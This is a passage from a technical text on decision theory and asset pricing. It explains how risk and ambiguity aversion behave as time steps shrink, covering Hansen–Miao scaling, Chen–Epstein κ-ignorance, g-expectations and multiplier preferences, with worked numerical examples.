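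When expected shortfall, the average of the worst outcomes, is applied at every time step with a fixed parameter, the measured risk grows as the steps get shorter. For a normal variable with standard deviation 0.2, the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes lies 0.41 below the mean. Chaining the same rule over twelve monthly steps gives 1.43, and over 252 daily steps it gives 6.5. Getting back to 0.41 with daily steps requires averaging the worst 94 per cent of outcomes each day, which is only slightly more cautious than taking the mean. Madan, Pistorius and Stadje (2013), in *On dynamic spectral risk measures, a limit theorem and optimal portfolio allocation*, prove a limit theorem for a family of such measures, and they also have to scale the parameters, in a way they describe as non-standard. Their random walks converge to processes that move by jumps. Stadje had earlier studied the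 Brownian setting.

A binomial walk and a walk with normal steps converge to the same Brownian motion if their variances agree, but the scaled semideviation yields different deductions for them. The average shortfall of a step below its mean is 0.5σ√Δ if the step is binary and about 0.4σ√Δ if it is normal. With β = 0.2 and σ = 0.2, the yearly deduction is 0.02 on the tree and 0.016 with normal steps, and the gap does not close as Δ goes to zero. A proportional deduction depends on the shape of the step's distribution, whereas a squared one depends only on its variance. Anyone who takes a limit along a tree should therefore calculate κ or s from the tree itself.

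Doubt about the size of the steps survives as the time step Δ shrinks, even when its range stays fixed. Suppose the steps are ±σ√Δ with equal probabilities, and the decision maker knows only that σ lies between 0.15 and 0.25. The expected change in v(X) over one step is about ½σ²v″Δ, so the worst case over σ is also of order Δ. For the payoff X(T), v″ is zero and the doubt has no effect. For the payoff X(T)², starting from X = 0 with a horizon of one year, the lowest value is 0.0225 and the highest is 0.0625, however short the steps are. Peng's G-expectation describes this doubt about volatility. Doubt about the direction of each step, by contrast, needs a band that narrows as Δ shrinks.

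### Outcomes by preference and scaling

In the table, "fixed" means that the parameter does not change with Δ, and the deductions for divergence preferences assume linear utility.

| Preference | Scaling | Deduction per period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion γ, known model | γ fixed | γσ²Δ/2 | Survives as risk aversion |
| Smooth, prior over drifts | α and q fixed | αqΔ²/2 | Ambiguity aversion vanishes; Kreps–Porteus limit |
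| Smooth, prior over drifts | α proportional to 1/Δ | Order Δ | Survives as doubt about drift |
| Smooth, with distorted prior weights | Distortion fixed | Order Δ | Survives as doubt about drift |
| Divergence, Brownian noise | θ fixed | σ²Δ/(2θψ″(1)) | Becomes extra risk aversion |
| Relative entropy, jumps | θ fixed | Order Δ | Becomes extra risk aversion |
| Other divergences, jumps | θ fixed | Order Δ | Survives; no expected-utility equivalent |
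| Maxmin over the direction of steps | η fixed | 2ησ√Δ | Explodes |
| Maxmin over the direction of steps | η = κ√Δ/2 | κσΔ | Survives as doubt about drift |
| Expected shortfall, chained | Tail fraction fixed | Order √Δ | Explodes |
| Maxmin over the size of steps | Range of σ fixed | Order Δ | Survives as doubt about volatility |

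## Scaling ambiguity aversion so that it does not vanish

A fixed penalty on changes to the prior makes the effect of smooth ambiguity aversion vanish as Δ goes to zero. The remedy is to shrink the penalty too. Hansen and Sargent (2011), in *Robustness and ambiguity in continuous time*, first worked out how such concerns can persist in a continuous-time limit, and Hansen and Miao extended the idea to a wider family of preferences. If κ(Δ) is the penalty per unit of relative entropy between priors, they set

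κ(Δ) = κΔ

for some constant κ (not the κ that set the width of the drift band in the maxmin walk). The coefficient of smooth ambiguity aversion is the reciprocal of this penalty. It becomes α/Δ, with α = 1/κ, and so grows as the periods get shorter.

### Two kinds of relative entropy

Suppose the decision maker has a prior over an unknown parameter and, for each of its values, a distribution for the next observation. The relative entropy between two such joint models is the relative entropy between their priors plus the average relative entropy between their distributions given the parameter.

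Hansen and Miao show that when an imaginary opponent can distort both the prior and the distribution of observations given the parameter, at the same penalty, the opponent changes only the predictive distribution. This is the distribution of the next observation after averaging over the parameter. The distribution of the parameter given that observation stays the same. To leading order in Δ, the decision maker makes an extra deduction for noise, as with the multiplier preference, but none for doubt about the parameter. Keeping that doubt as a separate effect therefore requires a separate penalty on the prior.

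Hansen and Sargent use statistical detection theory, which studies how often an observer would pick the wrong model from data, to decide how the prior's part of the entropy should change with the time step. In the running example, the yearly drift μ has a normal prior with variance q = 0.0004, and σ is 0.2. Lowering the prior mean by 0.02 has a relative entropy of 0.5, but the resulting shift in the predictive distribution of one day's change has a relative entropy of only 0.00002. Under a fixed penalty, the opponent is penalized for 0.5 units every day, or 126 units over 252 trading days, for a distortion that the year's data could hardly reveal. Making the penalty proportional to Δ reduces the year's total to 0.5 units, weighted by the yearly penalty.

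Detection error rates also help in choosing α. An observer who watches X for a year and must then decide between two drifts 0.02 apart will be wrong about 48 per cent of the time. After 100 years the error rate is still 31 per cent. A decision maker who guards against a drift 0.02 below the best estimate is therefore guarding against a possibility that the data have not ruled out.

### The adjustment for an unknown drift

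Let ν be the expected change in continuation value per unit of time, given the parameter. Over one period the expected change is νΔ. With coefficient α/Δ, the smooth certainty equivalent of this amount is

−(Δ/α) log E[exp(−(α/Δ) νΔ)] = Δ × { −(1/α) log E[exp(−αν)] }

The two Δs in the exponent cancel. Dividing by Δ leaves

−(1/α) log E[exp(−αν)]

where the expectation is over the decision maker's current beliefs about the parameter.

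The decision maker treats the drift like an uncertain payoff and takes its certainty equivalent. For small α this is roughly E[ν] − (α/2) Var(ν), and for a normal drift with mean m and variance q it is exactly m − αq/2. With α = 50 and q = 0.0004, the yearly deduction is 0.01 whether the periods are years, months or days, although the one-period coefficient rises from 50 to 600 and then to 12,600. The worst-case prior reweights each drift in proportion to exp(−αν), which in the normal case lowers the mean by αq = 0.02. The penalty term adds back half of this, leaving the net deduction of 0.01.

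### The full recursion

Most applications also need consumption along the way. Hansen and Miao start from the recursion

V(t)^(1−ρ) = (1 − e^(−δΔ)) C(t)^(1−ρ) + e^(−δΔ) V\*(t)^(1−ρ)

Here C is consumption, δ is the discount rate, and 1/ρ measures how readily the decision maker moves consumption between dates. V\* is the certainty equivalent of next period's value. To compute it, the decision maker first takes the parameter as known and applies constant relative risk aversion γ, then averages over the parameter by applying the exponential formula above to the logarithm of value.

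Given the parameter, suppose V grows at the expected rate ν with volatility σ_V, both as proportions of V. The first step turns the growth rate ν into ν − γσ_V²/2, and the second replaces ν by its ambiguity-adjusted value. To find the limit, divide the recursion by V^(1−ρ). For small Δ, the weight on consumption is about δΔ, and the last ratio is about 1 plus (1 − ρ) times the log change from V to V\*. Collecting the terms of order Δ gives

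0 = (δ/(1 − ρ)) [(C/V)^(1−ρ) − 1] − (1/α) log E[exp(−αν)] − (γ/2) σ_V²

The first term covers discounting and consumption, the second covers doubt about the drift, and the third covers risk. As α goes to zero, the second term becomes E[ν], and the equation reduces to the continuous-time recursive utility of Darrell Duffie and Larry Epstein. One can also add doubt about the noise through a relative-entropy penalty θ, but this again only raises γ by 1/θ.

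Hansen and Miao call their derivation heuristic. It identifies the generator but does not prove that the discrete values converge to a solution of the limiting equation.

A portfolio problem shows what the second term does. An investor puts a share w of wealth in a stock whose expected excess return over a safe asset is unknown, with mean m and variance q. Assume for simplicity that the investor does not learn. The terms that depend on w are

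wm − (α/2) w²q − (γ/2) w²σ²

so the best share is m/(γσ² + αq). With m = 0.04, γ = 2, σ = 0.2 and αq = 0.02, the investor holds 40 per cent in the stock. Without ambiguity aversion the share would be 50 per cent, and a daily model with α fixed at 50 would give 49.95 per cent.

Someone with γ = 2.5 and no ambiguity aversion would also put 40 per cent in this stock. Ellsberg's pattern appears in continuous time when the two investors are instead offered a second stock with the same mean and volatility but a known expected return. The ambiguity-averse investor would put 50 per cent in that stock, while the other would still put in 40.

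### A normal prior and a year of learning

Hansen and Miao test the scaling on the same learning decision maker as before, who has a horizon of one year and a normal prior for the drift μ, with mean m₀ and variance q₀. X is now log consumption, and the decision maker cares only about X(1), its level at the end of the year. After each period, Bayes' rule raises the estimate m by

(q/(σ² + Δq)) × (change in X − mΔ)

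and lowers the variance q by Δq²/(σ² + Δq). In the limit q falls at the rate q²/σ².

The value at date t has the form X(t) + (1 − t)m(t) − D(t), where D collects the deductions still to come. Hansen and Miao find the deduction for one period by asking how much the next value depends on μ. If μ is higher by one unit, X rises by Δ on average. The estimate also rises, by Δq/(σ² + Δq), and this higher estimate applies to the time that remains after the period, 1 − t − Δ. The total effect is ΔA, where A is the amplification from learning in the earlier formula:

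A = (σ² + (1 − t)q) / (σ² + Δq)

Since μ is normal with variance q, an exponential adjustment with coefficient c deducts (c/2)qΔ²A². With a fixed penalty c equals α, which gives the earlier deduction of order Δ² and a yearly total that goes to zero. With a scaled penalty c equals α/Δ, the deduction is (α/2)qA²Δ, and the total converges to an integral:

D(0) → ∫₀¹ (α/2) q(t)A(t)² dt = (αq₀/2) (1 + q₀/(2σ²))

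The table gives the year's ambiguity deduction when σ = 0.2. The coefficient α is 50 for the precise prior (standard deviation 0.02) and 0.5 for the vague one (standard deviation 0.2), so both have the same deduction in the annual model.

| Periods per year | Precise prior, fixed | Precise prior, scaled | Vague prior, fixed | Vague prior, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
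| 12 | 0.0008 | 0.0100 | 0.0012 | 0.0145 |
| 252 | 0.00004 | 0.0100 | 0.00006 | 0.0150 |

The scaled deduction does not vanish as the periods shorten, but with a vague prior it is 50% larger in the daily model than in the annual one. In the annual model, the decision maker learns only when the payoff arrives, so there is nothing left to forecast. With shorter periods, a bad January also lowers the forecast for the other eleven months, and the decision maker guards against this effect in every period. This raises the deduction by more than the falling variance reduces it.

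With constant relative risk aversion γ in place of log utility, the deduction per unit of time becomes

½A² [αq + (γ − 1)σ²]

Learning therefore amplifies the risk term by the same factor. When γ is 1, smooth ambiguity aversion with coefficient α/Δ and a robust choice of prior with penalty Δ/α give the same value.

### Large coefficients and unbounded drifts

If the possible drifts are bounded, raising α moves the adjusted drift towards the lowest of them. For example, if ν is 0 or 0.04 with equal probability, the adjusted drift is 0.019 for α = 5, 0.011 for α = 50 and 0.0014 for α = 500. In general, if the lowest drift has prior probability p, the adjusted drift exceeds it by at most (1/α) log(1/p), so the prior probabilities stop mattering as α grows. In the limit, the decision maker always uses the worst drift in a set. *Ambiguity, Risk, and Asset Returns in Continuous Time* (Chen and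 Epstein, 2002) studies this multiple-priors form.

If the drift is normally distributed, the deduction αq/2 is finite for every α but grows without limit as α increases, because the distribution has no lower bound and therefore no worst case.

If the prior has a fatter lower tail than the normal, the adjustment can become infinite at a finite α. For example, suppose the drift ν has the same standard deviation of 0.02, but its shortfall below a fixed ceiling is exponentially distributed. The expectation of exp(−αν) is then finite only if α is below 1/0.02 = 50.

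| α | Deduction, normal drift | Deduction, exponential lower tail |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| 45 | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| 50 | 0.010 | infinite |

Two priors with equal means and variances thus give entirely different answers at α = 50. Hansen and Miao relate this bound to the breakdown points of robust control theory, beyond which no policy keeps the worst-case loss finite. The same happens when ν falls with the square of a normally distributed parameter, as it often does in models with quadratic costs.

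The problem persists in the limit because of the scaling. With a fixed coefficient, the exponent is ανΔ, so the exponential tail causes no trouble once αΔ is below 50. Anyone using the scaled recursion must check the lower tail of ν, which depends on the policy as well as the prior, because the policy determines how strongly continuation value responds to the parameter.

### Does the coefficient become infinite?

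A natural objection is that α/Δ goes to infinity, so the decision maker in the limit must be infinitely ambiguity-averse. Suzuki raises a version of this objection in *A Continuous-Time Asset Pricing Model with Smooth Ambiguity Preferences* (2016), an earlier draft of the 2018 paper. He directs it at a 2011 model by Gindrat and Lefoll, in which the coefficient of ambiguity aversion also grows without bound as the periods shorten. Suzuki argues that attitudes to ambiguity, like attitudes to risk, belong to the person and should not depend on how finely time is divided.

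Hansen and Miao think the objection that aversion becomes infinite is misguided, and they compare α/Δ with a discount factor. A person who discounts by 0.95 a year discounts by 0.9957 a month and by 0.9999 a day. The factor goes to one as the period shrinks, which taken literally would mean no impatience, but the person is as impatient as before because the annual rate, −log 0.95 or about 5.1 per cent, stays the same. Similarly, α/Δ goes to infinity as Δ shrinks, but α still multiplies the variance of the estimated drift in the limit.

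This reply is convincing for doubt about drift. Expected values under two candidate drifts differ by order Δ in each period, the coefficient is of order 1/Δ, and the combined effect over a year is finite. The same holds for an unknown arrival rate of jumps, since expected values under two candidate rates also differ by order Δ.

The comparison is weaker for ambiguity that resolves all at once. The bet on black from Urn I, with a prior that puts equal weight on p = 0.2 and p = 0.8, was worth 0.456 with a coefficient of 1. If that is the coefficient for annual periods, the coefficient in a monthly model is 12 and the bet is worth 0.258. In a daily model it is worth 0.203. As Δ goes to zero, the value tends to 0.2, the maxmin value over the two compositions. The decision maker does become infinitely averse to this kind of ambiguity, because the prize does not shrink with the period. An investor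 waiting for the result of a drug trial on a known date faces such a bet.

Twelve monthly discount factors multiply to exactly the annual factor whatever the payoff, but twelve monthly ambiguity adjustments add up to the annual adjustment only in special cases, such as a normal drift without learning. With the vague prior, their sum exceeded the annual adjustment by 45 per cent. Hansen and Miao accept that no conversion between period lengths is perfect and defend theirs because its limit is tractable.

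The remaining objection is therefore about measurement. The constant α can describe a person's aversion to uncertain drifts per year, but it cannot also describe how that person bets on urns. An experimenter who estimates a coefficient from one-off bets has no period length by which to scale it. A coefficient fitted to annual data needs conversion before use in a monthly model, and the right conversion depends on how the ambiguity resolves.

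The coefficient can stay fixed, without scaling, if the smooth transformation is applied only once, to the whole horizon. *Time-consistency of optimal investment under smooth ambiguity* (2021) studies an investor who applies it this way and does not know a stock's drift, and finds that the plan that looks best at the start is not the one the investor will want to follow later. This happens because, over s remaining years, the unknown drift contributes a variance of qs² and noise contributes σ²s, so doubt about the drift matters less and less as the end approaches. Among the plans the investor will actually carry out, the best one becomes gradually riskier over time.

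*New Formulations of Ambiguous Volatility with an Application to Optimal Dynamic Contracting* (2021) applies the same linear scaling beyond priors, shrinking a penalty with the time step so that ambiguity about volatility remains in the limit.

### Distorting the prior's weights instead

Suzuki keeps the ambiguity attitude independent of the period length by moving it from the utility function to the probabilities. The idea comes from Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice under risk. In expected utility theory, a risk-averse person transforms payoffs with a concave function and weights them by their probabilities. In Yaari's theory, the person transforms the probabilities instead of the payoffs, giving bad outcomes more weight.

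Suzuki distorts the prior over models. The decision maker computes a certainty equivalent under each model, allowing for risk aversion. Let G(z) be the prior probability that this certainty equivalent exceeds z. The decision maker replaces G(z) with ϕ(G(z)), where ϕ is increasing, with ϕ(0) = 0 and ϕ(1) = 1, and takes the mean certainty equivalent under the distorted distribution. If ϕ is convex, models with low certainty equivalents gain weight. Suzuki shows that a more convex ϕ means more ambiguity aversion, with attitudes to risk and to the timing of consumption unchanged.

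The distortion depends only on the ranking of the models and their prior weights, and neither has to change as Δ shrinks. With ϕ(g) = g² and two equally likely drifts, 0 and 0.04, the higher drift gets a weight of ¼ instead of ½. The average drift falls from 0.02 to 0.01 at every period length. The bet on black is worth 0.35 in both an annual and a daily model. In the limit, the decision maker has the recursive utility of Duffie and Epstein with pessimistic beliefs about drift, so existing methods for that utility still apply.

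Suzuki's model therefore handles period length better than the scaled recursion, but it predicts different behaviour. In his model, which drift counts as the bad case depends on the position. Suppose a stock's drift is 0 or 0.04 with equal prior weight, and ϕ(g) = g² again. An investor considering buying the stock acts as if its drift were 0.01, while an investor considering selling it short fears a high drift and acts as if it were 0.03. If the safe interest rate is between 0.01 and 0.03, the investor does neither. Under the scaled smooth preference, by contrast, the deduction for ambiguity is proportional to the square of the position, so a small enough purchase or short sale is worthwhile whenever the safe rate differs from 0.02.

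Such a range of inaction is typical of maxmin preferences, and someone who chose the smooth model to avoid it will not want to reintroduce it. The draft concedes that Yaari's theory does not fully mirror expected utility, because it rests on a different independence axiom, and that behaviour under the new preference may therefore differ from behaviour under the original.

### Asset prices with a hidden state

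In Hansen and Miao's *Asset pricing under smooth ambiguity in continuous time* (2022), investors cannot observe a state that follows a Markov process, so they infer it from past data. The beliefs in the adjustment −(1/α) log E[exp(−αν)] are then the investors' current probabilities for the hidden state. The paper combines the limiting equation with recursive filtering, which updates these probabilities as data arrive. It characterises portfolios and the local trade-off between uncertainty and return, both of which change when investors are averse to ambiguity about the state.

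A two-state example gives a feel for the size of the effect. Suppose that the drift is 0.04 in good times and 0 in bad times, that α is 50, and that an investor's value moves one for one with the asset. The investor's worst-case belief multiplies the odds of bad times by exp(50 × 0.04), about 7.4. The extra expected return that the investor requires, on top of the reward for risk, is the gap between the average drift under the actual beliefs and under the worst-case ones. (This leaves out the further effect of learning on future values.)

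| Probability of good times | Worst-case probability | Extra return required, per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.12 | 1.52 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The required return is low when investors feel sure that times are good and rises steeply when bad news makes them doubt it. It peaks when they assign a probability of 0.73 to good times, and would peak near 0.5 if α were very small.

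Suzuki's draft shows the same pattern in a fuller model. Consumption grows by an average of 2.3 per cent a year in the good state and shrinks by 6.8 per cent in the bad one, and dividends vary more. The economy is in the good state 96 per cent of the time. The distortion is ϕ(g) = g^(1+a), relative risk aversion is 2, and the benchmark is United States data for 1871 to 1993.

| | Average weight on good state | Safe rate, per cent | Equity premium, per cent |
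|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 95.6 | 3.46 | 0.49 |
| a = 0.5 | 94.2 | 3.18 | 1.84 |
| a = 1.3 | 92.4 | 2.66 | 5.75 |
| Data | – | 2.66 | 5.75 |

Moving about three percentage points of weight from the good state to the bad one raises the equity premium (the average return on shares above the safe rate) more than tenfold. Suzuki chose a and the discount rate to produce the exact match in the last two rows, so that match does not test the theory. Suzuki also wanted the model to match the standard deviations, but did not fit either parameter to them. The standard deviation of share returns above the safe rate is 18.4 per cent in the model, against 19.0 in the data, while that of the safe rate is much too low, at 1.2 per cent against 5.1.

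The draft also compares its results with those of Ju and Miao's *Ambiguity, Learning, and Asset Returns* (2012), a discrete-time model with the original smooth preference. Fitted to annual periods, that model reproduces the same safe rate and premium and nearly the same volatility of share returns. The smooth approach can therefore keep its empirical successes in continuous time, provided that the ambiguity attitude enters in a form that does not vanish in the limit. But ambiguity aversion does not produce the premium by itself. When Suzuki ties the willingness to shift consumption over time to risk aversion, as ordinary power utility does, and sets relative risk aversion to 3.5, raising a from 0 to 1.3 increases the premium only from 0.61 to 0.62 per cent.

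## Ambiguity about drift: multiple priors, multiplier preferences and g-expectations

The scaled maxmin walk, in which the band of upward probabilities narrows like √Δ, has a counterpart built directly in continuous time. Chen and Epstein (2002) start from a benchmark P under which B is a Brownian motion. An alternative model gives B a drift h. For each date and each history, the decision maker specifies a set H of values h may take. The set of models contains one for every process h that always stays in H.

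Such a set is rectangular, because the choice of h at one moment places no restriction on h at any other. A cap on the expected integral of h² over the whole horizon does not give a rectangular set. A large h early on tightens the limit on h later, so the early part of one model cannot always be combined with the late part of another.

Chen and Epstein require each H to be closed and convex, to lie within a common bound, and to contain zero, so that the benchmark is one of the models. They show that the same events are then impossible under every model, and that for any payoff, a single model gives the lowest conditional expectation at every date.

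### The equation for utility

One step of a binary tree shows where the equation comes from. If the value next period is Y₁ after an upward move of √Δ and Y₂ after a downward move, the exposure to noise is

Z = (Y₁ − Y₂)/(2√Δ)

If the upward probability can be anywhere within κ√Δ/2 of one half, the lowest expected value is the average of Y₁ and Y₂ minus κ|Z|Δ. Repeating this step back from T and letting Δ go to zero leads to a backward stochastic differential equation (BSDE). Its general form, which allows for consumption c along the way, is

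V(t) = F + ∫ₜᵀ [ f(c, V) + min { hZ : h ∈ H } ] ds − ∫ₜᵀ Z dB

F is the payoff at the final date. The function f combines the utility from consumption with the effect of discounting. With ordinary additive utility, it is u(c) − βV, where β is the discount rate. The minimum is the ambiguity term. A drift of h changes the value at the rate hZ, and the decision maker assumes the worst permitted h. The last integral removes the effect of surprises that arrive between t and T, so that V(t) depends only on what the decision maker knows at t.

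Both V and Z are unknown. Z is the volatility of utility and depends on the plan. If consumption and the payoff are certain, Z is zero, and doubt about the drift of B has no effect, however large H is.

Chen and Epstein prove that the equation has exactly one solution if f is Lipschitz in V, meaning that its slope in V is bounded. The solution equals the lowest utility over the whole set of models, and it satisfies the recursion between any two dates, which gives dynamic consistency. Minimising once over complete models therefore gives the same result as minimising over h at every instant, as in discrete time.

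Chen and Epstein's leading example is κ-ignorance, in which H is the interval from −κ to κ at every date. The minimum is then −κ|Z|. With several independent Brownian motions, each can have its own κ, and a κ of zero means that the decision maker trusts the benchmark completely for that source of noise. The intervals do not depend on the past, so there is no learning. Chen and Epstein compare this to drawing once from each of a sequence of Ellsberg urns, where the decision maker learns little about the next urn from earlier draws. The general model lets H depend on data, but they propose no specific rule for this dependence.

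### Solving the equation for a bet

Take a payoff F that is an increasing function of B(T), and no consumption before T. A higher B(t) is then always good news, so Z is never negative and −κ|Z| is simply −κZ. The equation becomes

V(t) = F − ∫ₜᵀ Z (dB + κ ds)

Under the model with constant drift −κ, B(s) + κs is a Brownian motion, so the integral has mean zero and V(t) is the expected payoff. For F = B(T), the solution is V(t) = B(t) − κ(T − t), with Z = 1.

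Now let F pay 1 if B(1) is positive and 0 otherwise. Under the worst model, B(1) is normal with mean −κ and variance 1, so with κ = 0.2 the bet is worth 0.42. For the opposite bet, which pays 1 if B(1) is negative, the worst drift is +κ and the value is also 0.42. If the decision maker has no doubts about a second Brownian motion, the same bet on it is worth 0.50, which gives Ellsberg's pattern.

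For other payoffs, the worst drift can change sign over time. Suppose the bet pays 1 if B(1) is between −1 and 1. The worst drift always points away from zero, so it reverses whenever B crosses zero.

| Models considered, κ = 0.2 | Lowest probability of ending between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|
| Benchmark only | 0.683 |
| Constant drifts from −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.673 |
| All drifts within the same limits | 0.616 |

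The last figure comes from a closed formula in *A Central Limit Theorem for Sets of Probability Measures* (Chen and Epstein, 2020). The formula is for the highest probability, so the calculation reverses the signs of the drifts. The highest probability is 0.743, which is also outside the range that constant drifts can produce.

Someone who thinks the drift is unknown but constant should therefore not use κ-ignorance for this bet, because most of the deduction comes from models in which the drift keeps changing direction. The two balls from Urn I present the same difficulty.

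The main theorem of the 2020 paper derives this BSDE from discrete experiments. Each experiment has a known variance and a mean that may lie anywhere in a fixed interval, and the set of models is rectangular. In the sum, the means have weight 1/n and the noise has weight 1/√n, which keeps the drift finite. As n grows, the highest expected value of a bounded continuous function of the sum tends to the solution of the BSDE with drift in that interval. Unlike in the ordinary central limit theorem, the limit is not normal, because the drift that produces the highest expected value can vary with the path.

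### Separate prices for risk and ambiguity

If consumption grows at a mean rate m with volatility s, Chen and Epstein find that utility depends on the adjusted growth rate

m − γs²/2 − κ|s|

where γ is relative risk aversion. With s = 0.02, γ = 2 and κ = 0.1, risk lowers the growth rate by 0.0004 and ambiguity lowers it by 0.002. Halving s divides the risk term by four but the ambiguity term only by two, so ambiguity matters relatively more when consumption is smooth.

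For an investor who can buy a stock with a constant excess return m and volatility σ, the optimal share is

(m/σ − κ)/(γσ)

as long as κ is below m/σ. With the earlier values m = 0.04, σ = 0.2 and γ = 2, a κ of 0.1 lowers the share from 50 to 25 per cent. If κ exceeds 0.2, the investor holds none of the stock. Chen and Epstein suggest that differences in κ may help explain why investors hold so few foreign shares. If the noise in the two markets is independent, a domestic stock with κ = 0.05 and a foreign one with κ = 0.15, otherwise identical to the stock above, would get shares of 37.5 and 12.5 per cent.

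The worst-case model is itself an ordinary probability model, so an investor who believed it and had no ambiguity aversion would hold the same portfolio and pay the same prices as an ambiguity-averse investor. Chen and Epstein accept this for any single market equilibrium but argue that the two investors would behave differently in other settings. Economists judge whether a level of risk aversion is plausible by asking how people would bet on coin flips, then apply the same level to shares. This is a mistake if people treat shares as ambiguous and coins as merely risky.

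They also prove that no single belief can reproduce the preference across all choices. When the uncertainty in consumption plans resolves entirely at one instant, the decision maker ranks the plans by their probabilities under a single model only if the preference reduces to the recursive utility of Duffie and Epstein, which has no ambiguity aversion.

### The g-expectation

Without consumption, the equation for V is a special case of a construction by Peng. Jiang (2008), in *Convexity, translation invariance and subadditivity for g-expectations and related risk measures*, sets it out as follows. Take a function g(t, y, z), the driver, that is Lipschitz in y and z and is zero whenever z is zero. For a payoff F with finite variance, solve

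Y(t) = F + ∫ₜᵀ g(s, Y, Z) ds − ∫ₜᵀ Z dB

The g-expectation of F is Y(0), and its conditional g-expectation at date t is Y(t). The g-expectation is the ordinary expectation when g = 0, the value of F under κ-ignorance when g = −κ|z|, and the highest expectation over the same models when g = κ|z|.

Every g-expectation leaves constants unchanged, and if one payoff is never lower than another, its value is at least as high. Constants are unchanged because g is zero at z = 0, so a sure payoff, which has no exposure to noise, gets no adjustment. Jiang shows that further properties of the preference correspond exactly to properties of the driver g.

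| Property of the g-expectation | Condition on the driver |
|---|---|
| Adding a sure amount k adds exactly k | g does not depend on y |
| Convex | g does not depend on y and is convex in z |
| Subadditive: the value of a sum is at most the sum of the values | g does not depend on y and is subadditive in z |
| Sublinear: subadditive and proportional to the stake | g does not depend on y and is sublinear in z |

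The highest expectation, with driver κ|z|, has all four properties. The lowest expectation has driver −κ|z|, which is concave, so a mixture of two payoffs is worth at least the average of their values. This is why an agent with maxmin preferences likes to hedge.

If a g-expectation ℰ is convex, it is also translation invariant. The payoff (1 − 1/n)F + k is a mixture of F, with weight 1 − 1/n, and the constant nk, with weight 1/n. By convexity, its value is at most (1 − 1/n)ℰ[F] + k. Letting n go to infinity gives ℰ[F + k] ≤ ℰ[F] + k. Applying the same inequality to F + k and −k gives the reverse inequality.

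Jiang also proves that the driver can be recovered from prices over short periods. Consider a payoff of y plus z times the change in B over the next ε units of time. Its value minus y, divided by ε, converges to g(t, y, z) at almost every date as ε goes to zero. By this continuous-time version of the one-period test, the deduction per unit of time on a small normal gamble determines the whole preference.

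Jiang cites a theorem by Coquet and colleagues that, under Brownian uncertainty, a time-consistent nonlinear expectation must be a g-expectation if it is bounded by another g-expectation of a suitable kind. However, the restriction on the driver's slope excludes multiplier preferences.

### Multiplier preferences and the quadratic driver

Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, let the drift h take any value but charge for it. The penalty is θh²/2 per unit of time, which is θ times the rate at which relative entropy accumulates. At each instant, the decision maker minimises

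hZ + θh²/2

The minimum is at h = −Z/θ and equals −Z²/(2θ). The worst drift is therefore proportional to the exposure Z, whereas under κ-ignorance only the sign of the worst drift depends on Z.

For a bounded payoff F, the BSDE with this driver has an explicit solution. Its differential form is dV = Z²/(2θ) dt + Z dB. Itô's formula, the chain rule for diffusions, gives

d exp(−V/θ) = exp(−V/θ) [ −dV/θ + Z²/(2θ²) dt ] = −exp(−V/θ) (Z/θ) dB

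The terms in dt cancel, so exp(−V/θ) has no drift. Its value today is the expectation of exp(−F/θ), and

V(0) = −θ log E^P[exp(−F/θ)]

This is the discrete-time formula again, so a constant θ still gives the same values as exponential utility with risk aversion 1/θ.

Hansen and colleagues obtain the same equivalence in control problems, where the decision maker chooses actions that affect a state x. Let U be current utility, δ the discount rate, and b and σ the drift and volatility of x. The value V(x) satisfies

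δV = max over actions { U + bV′ + ½σ²V″ − σ²(V′)²/(2θ) }

Engineers had already studied this equation as risk-sensitive control, in which the controller trusts the model but dislikes variation in future values. If the order of maximising and minimising does not matter, the robust plan is also the ordinary optimal plan for someone who firmly believes the worst-case model.

### Telling distrust from risk aversion

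Since the values coincide, we can separate distrust from risk aversion only by comparing different decision problems. One such comparison changes the source of the noise, as Ellsberg's two urns do. If the decision maker trusts the odds of B₁ but not those of B₂, only the drift of B₂ is allowed to vary, subject to a penalty, and the driver is −Z₂²/(2θ), with no deduction for B₁. Using the same θ for both sources removes this difference.

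Another comparison varies the size of the position. Let the payoff be λσB(1), where σ = 0.2 and λ is the number of units held.

| Units held, λ | Deduction with κ = 0.1 | Deduction with θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 |

A risk-averse person with exponential utility would show the right-hand column. A person who distrusts the benchmark might show either column, depending on what stays fixed when the problem changes. Hansen and colleagues show that θ can be read as the Lagrange multiplier on a limit η for total relative entropy. If η is fixed, θ must change with the problem. For this payoff, a limit of η = 0.005 allows a constant drift of 0.1 in either direction over the year, whatever the size of the position. The multiplier that gives the same worst drift is θ = 2 for one unit and θ = 20 for ten. Risk aversion, by contrast, is supposed to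 stay the same across problems.

Limiting total entropy over the horizon, which gives the non-rectangular set described earlier, raises a dispute about dynamic consistency. Chen and Epstein object that later preferences then depend on what might have happened in branches that did not occur, since those branches may have used up part of the entropy allowance. Hansen and colleagues respond by tracking the remaining entropy as an additional state variable. The decision maker can then solve the problem date by date and reach the plan chosen at the outset. Hansen and colleagues call this dynamic consistency in a useful sense, but it is weaker than the property Chen and Epstein require, because the decision maker must remember how the original allowance was divided. A fixed penalty θ avoids the extra variable, so it is easier to use in applications.

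The value of θ should also be judged against attitudes to known gambles if it measures risk aversion, but against detection error rates if it measures distrust. The same value may therefore look absurd as a degree of risk aversion but reasonable as a degree of distrust.

### From one-period measures to drivers

The limits discussed so far start from preferences that already refer to drift. Banks and insurers more often start from a one-period risk measure, but chaining such a measure over short steps makes the measured risk grow without bound as the steps shrink. Stadje (2010), in *Extending dynamic convex risk measures from discrete time to continuous time*, rescales the one-period measures so that a limit exists.

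A convex risk measure is the maximum, over alternative models, of the expected loss minus a penalty on the model. On a binary tree with step length Δ, direct chaining applies the penalty for a drift h to the likelihood ratios 1 + h√Δ and 1 − h√Δ. For example, expected shortfall at tail fraction α permits any ratio up to 1/α, so the largest permitted drift grows like 1/√Δ as Δ shrinks. Stadje instead applies the penalty to 1 + h and 1 − h, as if the step had length one, and multiplies the result by Δ, so the permitted drifts do not depend on the step length.

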